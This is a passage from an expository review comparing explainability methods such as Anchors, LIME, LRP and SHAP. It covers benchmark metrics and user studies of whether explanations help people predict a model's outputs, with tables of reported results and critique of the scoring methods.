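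Newer tests try to avoid strange pictures, but their results don't yet agree with those of older tests. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports a ranking that differs significantly from those of the usual tests, especially for convolutional networks. Its test separates the better methods more clearly from a random order, which is useful but doesn't show that it ranks those methods correctly.

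### Anchors against LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their test on new table rows for both LIME and Anchors. For each method, a simulated user predicted the model's output from one explanation. The Anchors user made a prediction only when the rule applied, while the naive LIME user applied LIME's linear model to every row, however different it was from the original.

A third, more careful user applied LIME's linear model only when it gave a probability above a threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the threshold for each dataset and model so that this user's precision on the test set matched that of Anchors, and then compared coverage. These are the results for the neural networks:

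| Dataset | Precision, Anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Reoffending | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The precision columns compare an Anchors user, who skips most rows, with a naive LIME user, who makes a prediction for every row. On the income data, the Anchors user skips 92.4% of the rows. If that user had to toss a coin for those, about 53% of all the predictions would be right, compared with 79.6% for naive LIME. Anchors is therefore better than LIME only if the user can decline to predict.

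The coverage columns are a fairer comparison. LIME had higher coverage in five of the nine combinations of dataset and model, and Anchors in the other four. But LIME, unlike Anchors, needed a tuned threshold, and real users could not reproduce its result because they would not know the right one. The thresholds ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models trained on the same data.

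Anchors gains more than LIME when the user sees several well-chosen explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues picked explanations that together covered as many validation rows as possible. For the boosted trees on the reoffending data, coverage rose from 4.8% on average with one anchor to about 50% with ten. At equal precision, the chosen anchors covered more than the chosen LIME explanations, although neither method had a clear lead when the explanations were picked at random.

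### Turning anchors into scores

*Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) compares Anchors with LIME and SHAP on random forests, which combine many decision trees. Its measures need a score for each feature, so it converts the anchors into scores. A feature's score is the share of rows that fail the anchor's condition on it. For example, if the anchor contains "age between 28 and 37" and a fifth of the rows meet that condition, age scores 0.8.

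The faithfulness test replaced one feature at a time with zero or its average and checked whether the top-ranked features caused the largest changes. The stability test added noise to the data used by the explanation method and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. The table shows average places among four explanations, where 1 is best. The fourth explanation combined the other three.

| Dataset | Faithfulness: Anchors | LIME | SHAP | Stability: Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
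|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Taiwan credit | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| PAKDD2010 credit | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Student depression | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

SHAP is clearly the most stable method and Anchors the least. This fits the earlier finding that several rules can be equally good anchors for one prediction, so a small disturbance can make the search return a different one.

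The faithfulness results are too noisy to rank the methods. Each average comes from ten rows or fewer. In another run on the PAKDD2010 data, Anchors improved from 3.0 to 2.2 while LIME worsened from 1.9 to 2.5. Anchors did worse by a statistically significant margin only on the breast cancer data.

The conversion also puts Anchors at a disadvantage because it measures how rare a condition is rather than how much the model depends on it. Features outside the rule all score zero, so their order means nothing. Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether anchors make good rankings, not whether the rules hold, which is reasonable for their purpose of combining explanations.

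### Measures that favour one method

A removal test favors occlusion. If the test uses the same replacement, patches and output score as occlusion did, no other ranking can do better on the first deletion, because occlusion ranks features by how much the score falls when each one is removed. SHAP has a weaker advantage because it averages the effects of many removals. Blücher and colleagues point out more generally that removal tests share all the design choices of explanation methods that remove features.

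Occlusion's advantage shrinks with more deletions, as the BERT experiments by You and colleagues showed. Arras and colleagues deleted at most three words, which kept their test close to what occlusion measures, so they used occlusion as the upper mark. LRP's score of 97 is strong evidence in its favor because it came close to occlusion on a test that suits occlusion.

That argument is weaker if the user chose LRP's rules or its γ by their removal scores, because the LRP explanation was then also tuned to the test. Testing with a replacement that was not used to compute or tune any of the explanations reduces both problems.

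*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall in score to isolated altered pixels, which make the picture unlike those the network was trained on. This effect may help methods that rank scattered pixels highest and put occlusion with large patches at a disadvantage.

Precision also favours Anchors, because the search selects rules for their precision. High precision on similar data therefore shows that the search worked, not that a rule is the better kind of explanation. The naive user also applied LIME's linear model far from the original input, although Ribeiro and colleagues could fairly reply that LIME gives users no indication of where to stop applying it. A better comparison would let both methods abstain and would measure their precision at several fixed levels of coverage.

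Tests on tasks with known answers, such as the subtraction task, don't define importance by removal. Their weakness is that they rely on the network solving the task in the intended way. This assumption is reasonable for an LSTM that subtracts almost perfectly, but it would have been wrong for the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag.

None of these experiments compares LRP with Anchors directly. A user could do so by turning a relevance map into a rule, adding features from most to least relevant until the precision reaches 0.95. In the two-input network, this takes one step and gives the same rule as Anchors. Since Anchors searches for such rules and LRP doesn't, a relevance map that needs only slightly more features than Anchors is still a good result.

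The opposite comparison deletes the anchor's features from the input and, separately, the same number of features ranked highest in the relevance map. This would be unfair to Anchors when the input contains features that can substitute for each other. In the review with eight words of praise, where any three are enough for a positive label, deleting the anchor's two words leaves six, so the label stays positive even though the anchor is correct.

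## Whether people predict the model better with these explanations

An explanation can describe a network accurately even if readers still can't predict what the network will do next. Researchers test whether people can make such predictions with a simulation test, in which people study a model's predictions along with explanations and then predict its output for new inputs. An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong.

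The test has two common forms. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for new inputs, separate from the ones explained. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input with its prediction and explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation doesn't measure whether it helps them predict the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with correct answers in the simulation test, although their data can't rule out a small association.

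Misleading explanations can also lead people to trust a biased model. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 41 people and a model that based bail decisions on prohibited features such as race or gender. People were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when a misleading explanation named more acceptable reasons, such as earlier time in jail. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), people who better understood a loan model that favoured men tended to trust it slightly less.

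### Students who could answer "I don't know"

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors and LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. Each student browsed ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten new cases. The student made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing two. Each student used LIME on either the income data or the reoffending data, and Anchors on the other. The researchers told students to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

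| Explanations seen | Income: answers correct | Income: cases answered | Income: seconds per case | Reoffending: answers correct | Reoffending: cases answered | Reoffending: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| One from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
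| Two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues use "precision" here for the share of the student's answers that are correct and "coverage" for the share of cases the student answers, so both terms describe the student rather than the rule.

Before and after seeing explanations, the students also predicted how a visual question answering system, which answers questions about a picture, would respond to 20 questions. The system could choose among only five answers.

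| Explanations seen | First picture: answers correct | First picture: questions answered | First picture: seconds | Second picture: answers correct | Second picture: questions answered | Second picture: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 |
| LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 |
| Anchors | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 |

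LIME hurt students' predictions most on the first picture. With LIME, they answered far more questions than they had without an explanation, but were wrong more often. Students with Anchors answered fewer questions and were nearly always right.

On the income data, this caution led to fewer right answers. After two explanations, the Anchors group was right in about 54% of all cases and the LIME group in about 71%, while both groups were wrong in about 8%. Anchors was still much faster to use. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred it, and many commented that applying a rule was easier than combining LIME's weights.

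The students may also have used more than the anchor. Single anchors for the income data covered only about a tenth of the test rows on average, but students answered 43.1% of the cases after seeing one. Either they saw unusually broad anchors, or they also relied on common sense and the predictions they had browsed. If the groups were equal in size, the perfect score comes from only about 56 answers by 13 students.

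### The same methods when everyone has to answer

Hase and Bansal required students to answer for every input, so students could not improve their scores by skipping difficult cases. They also chose the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their income model was 83% accurate, so on ordinary data a student who could guess people's real incomes would usually match the model without understanding it. On the balanced inputs, guessing real incomes does no better than chance.

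Thirty-two undergraduates gave 2,166 answers about film reviews and incomes in a test of five explanation methods. For forward simulation, they studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted how an edit to an input would affect the model's output, before and after seeing an explanation of the original prediction. The table gives the change in the students' accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

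| Test | Accuracy before explanations | Change with LIME | Change with Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, both forms of the test | 62.7% | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 |
| Incomes, both forms of the test | 70.7% | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Forward simulation, both datasets | 69.7% | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +0.9 ± 10.5 |
| Counterfactual simulation, both datasets | 63.1% | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data is statistically significant (p = 0.014). Even that result needs some caution, because Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two datasets. If none of the methods worked and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about 13%. Students might also have improved a little from seeing the same examples a second time, whichever explanation they were shown.

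The study does not show that LIME is better than Anchors, either. On the income data, the plausible range for LIME's gain, 2 to 20 points, overlaps with the range for the change with Anchors, −4 to 14. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) also ranked LIME above Anchors when software agents made the predictions, but that is weak evidence of how people use the explanations.

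### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Suppose Ribeiro and colleagues' students had tossed a coin whenever they answered "I don't know". Their accuracy over all cases would have been roughly as follows:

| Explanations seen | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 71% |
| One from LIME | 66% | 77% |
| One anchor | 72% | 62% |
| Two from LIME | 81% | 64% |
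| Two anchors | 73% | 71% |

Each method now leads in two of the four comparisons, and on the reoffending data people never do better with Anchors than with no explanation. As with the simulated users, the advantage of Anchors depends on letting people abstain. Scores that allow abstaining suit tasks where people can skip doubtful cases, such as deciding which predictions need a closer look, but they are a poor guide to tasks where every case needs an answer.

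Memory probably mattered too. Students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study had one or two explanations to remember, while those in Hase and Bansal's study had 16 and could not look back at them during forward simulation. Some of the students in Hase and Bansal's study said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

In one example from the counterfactual test, the model labelled this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed "rich" and "human", and the model labelled it negative. The anchor could not help students predict this, because it no longer applied to the edited review. LIME gave its five chosen words weights below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91, so it also gave students little reason to expect a new label. After seeing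 explanations from the various methods, students got only 7 of 13 answers right.

### LRP heatmaps and the network's mistakes

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested LRP with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. The network was a version of VGG-16 that detects 20 kinds of objects. Participants predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new pictures. For each new picture, they saw 12 similar training pictures with the network's results, including some of its mistakes. Half of the participants also saw an LRP heatmap beside each training picture, but nobody saw one for the new picture.

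People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one extra correct answer out of 14 pictures. Showing the network's scores for the training pictures did not significantly change accuracy, and neither heatmaps nor scores changed how confident people felt.

Even 60.7% is low for this set of pictures, because someone who answered "yes" every time would have been right 71% of the time. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 pictures, correctly in six and wrongly in four, and missed a real animal in the other four. Participants did not know these proportions, but the comparison shows that they had learned little about the network's mistakes.

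| What the network did | Correct predictions, all participants |
|---|---|
| Detected an animal that was there | 79.4% |
| Reported an animal that was not there | 46.9% |
| Missed an animal that was there | 36.7% |

Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. They may have looked for the animal themselves and assumed the network would detect it too. Heatmaps are least useful when the network misses an animal. Alqaraawi and colleagues note that the heatmaps usually highlight very little in those pictures and cannot show evidence that is absent.

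The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants named features that they thought affected the network. Of the features named by people with heatmaps, 83.9% were parts that a heatmap could highlight, such as legs, tail or outline, compared with 54.6% for people without heatmaps. People with heatmaps also mentioned the background or colour of the horse pictures less often. A heatmap cannot mark properties of the whole picture, such as contrast, lighting and blur, although these can also affect a network. The results are shares of all the features named, so they don't prove that people with heatmaps stopped considering these properties.

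A person who knows that the legs matter still doesn't know how far the score will fall if the legs are hidden, or whether the tail can compensate for them. A new picture also shows the animal at a different size and angle, so the person has to guess how the highlighted parts apply to it.

The study used only the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which had done badly in the convergence tests on VGG-16. Maps from a composite of rules might have helped people more.

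Labarta and colleagues used an easier task, in which the heatmap was for the same picture participants were asked about. Their 139 participants saw a picture, its correct label and one explanation, and judged whether the network's hidden prediction was right. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Confidence scores for the network's top three classes | 69.8% |
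| Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap method | 60.3% |
| LRP | 58.3% |
| SHAP | 55.8% |
| LIME | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.2% |

With LRP, participants recognised 74.8% of the correct predictions. Half of the cases were correct predictions, so an overall score of 58.3% means they recognised only about 42% of the wrong ones. As in Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, people overestimated the network. Three confidence scores helped them more than any heatmap did, which is a strong reason to show such scores when the aim is to catch errors.

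### What the newer studies add

Kaufman and colleagues compared Anchors with five other displays, including LIME and two SHAP charts. Each of 438 people saw one type of display for the same seven loan applicants. Participants had to identify the model's decision, the most important feature, and the features that pushed the decision each way. Understanding was highest with LIME, at 41.2 points, and lowest with Anchors, at 23.0. Anchors was bound to do badly on the questions about features because it gives features no weights.

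The study also included no questions about new applicants, where an anchor should help. The researchers gave all six displays the same feature order and contributions to isolate the visual design, so the result applies more to how explanations are presented than to the methods that compute them. It still shows that people who want to know how much each feature mattered should not have to work it out from an anchor.

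*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used artificial heatmaps whose accuracy the researchers could control. Participants learned to predict the output of a simulated classifier, which depended on peaks and troughs in one part of a time series. More accurate heatmaps did not always lead to better predictions, and even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants predicted well. A better score in a removal test may therefore not help the people who read the heatmaps.

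In the same experiment, some participants predicted the classifier's outputs accurately but described its rule incorrectly. Accurate heatmaps helped more people state the right rule, so a simulation test that measures only predictions can miss part of what people learn from an explanation.

### When a rule helps and when weights help

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared explanations in the form of rules and weights in a study of 340 people, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check. The rules came from a small decision tree and the weights from a linear model, not from Anchors or LRP. The tree and the linear model each approximated a neural network over the whole dataset. One network classified mushrooms and the other rated wines.

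Rules worked well when people could see them. With the tree on the screen, people predicted the mushroom network correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people looking at weights. The mushroom data contain more nonlinear relationships than the wine data, and rules can describe these better than weights can. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy to 63.9% on the mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on the wines, where people who had learned the weights still reached 72.3% from memory.

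People were also better at finding a change that would flip the wine network's prediction when they had weights, succeeding in 43.6% of cases compared with 26.8% with rules. There was no significant difference on the mushroom data. An anchor would probably be less useful than a tree for this task, because a tree also shows which conditions lead to the other label.

These results suggest that people should be able to see an anchor while they use it and to leave a case undecided when the rule doesn't apply. Under those conditions, Anchors helps people predict faster and make fewer wrong predictions. If people have to predict every case, neither Ribeiro and colleagues' data nor Hase and Bansal's show a reliable advantage over LIME. On film reviews, neither Anchors nor LIME clearly helped.

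The evidence supports using LRP heatmaps to form guesses about what the network relies on, then testing those guesses by editing the picture, as with the horse and the source tag. People who have only the heatmaps predict the network's output slightly better than people without them, but still overlook many of its errors.

A limited search found no user study that directly compares LRP heatmaps with Anchors rules. Text would suit such a comparison because both methods can mark words in the same sentence. Participants could predict the model's output in every case and say which predictions they would rather withhold, so that researchers could score the answers with and without those predictions. One group should see randomly chosen highlights, since any marked word may lead people to read more carefully.
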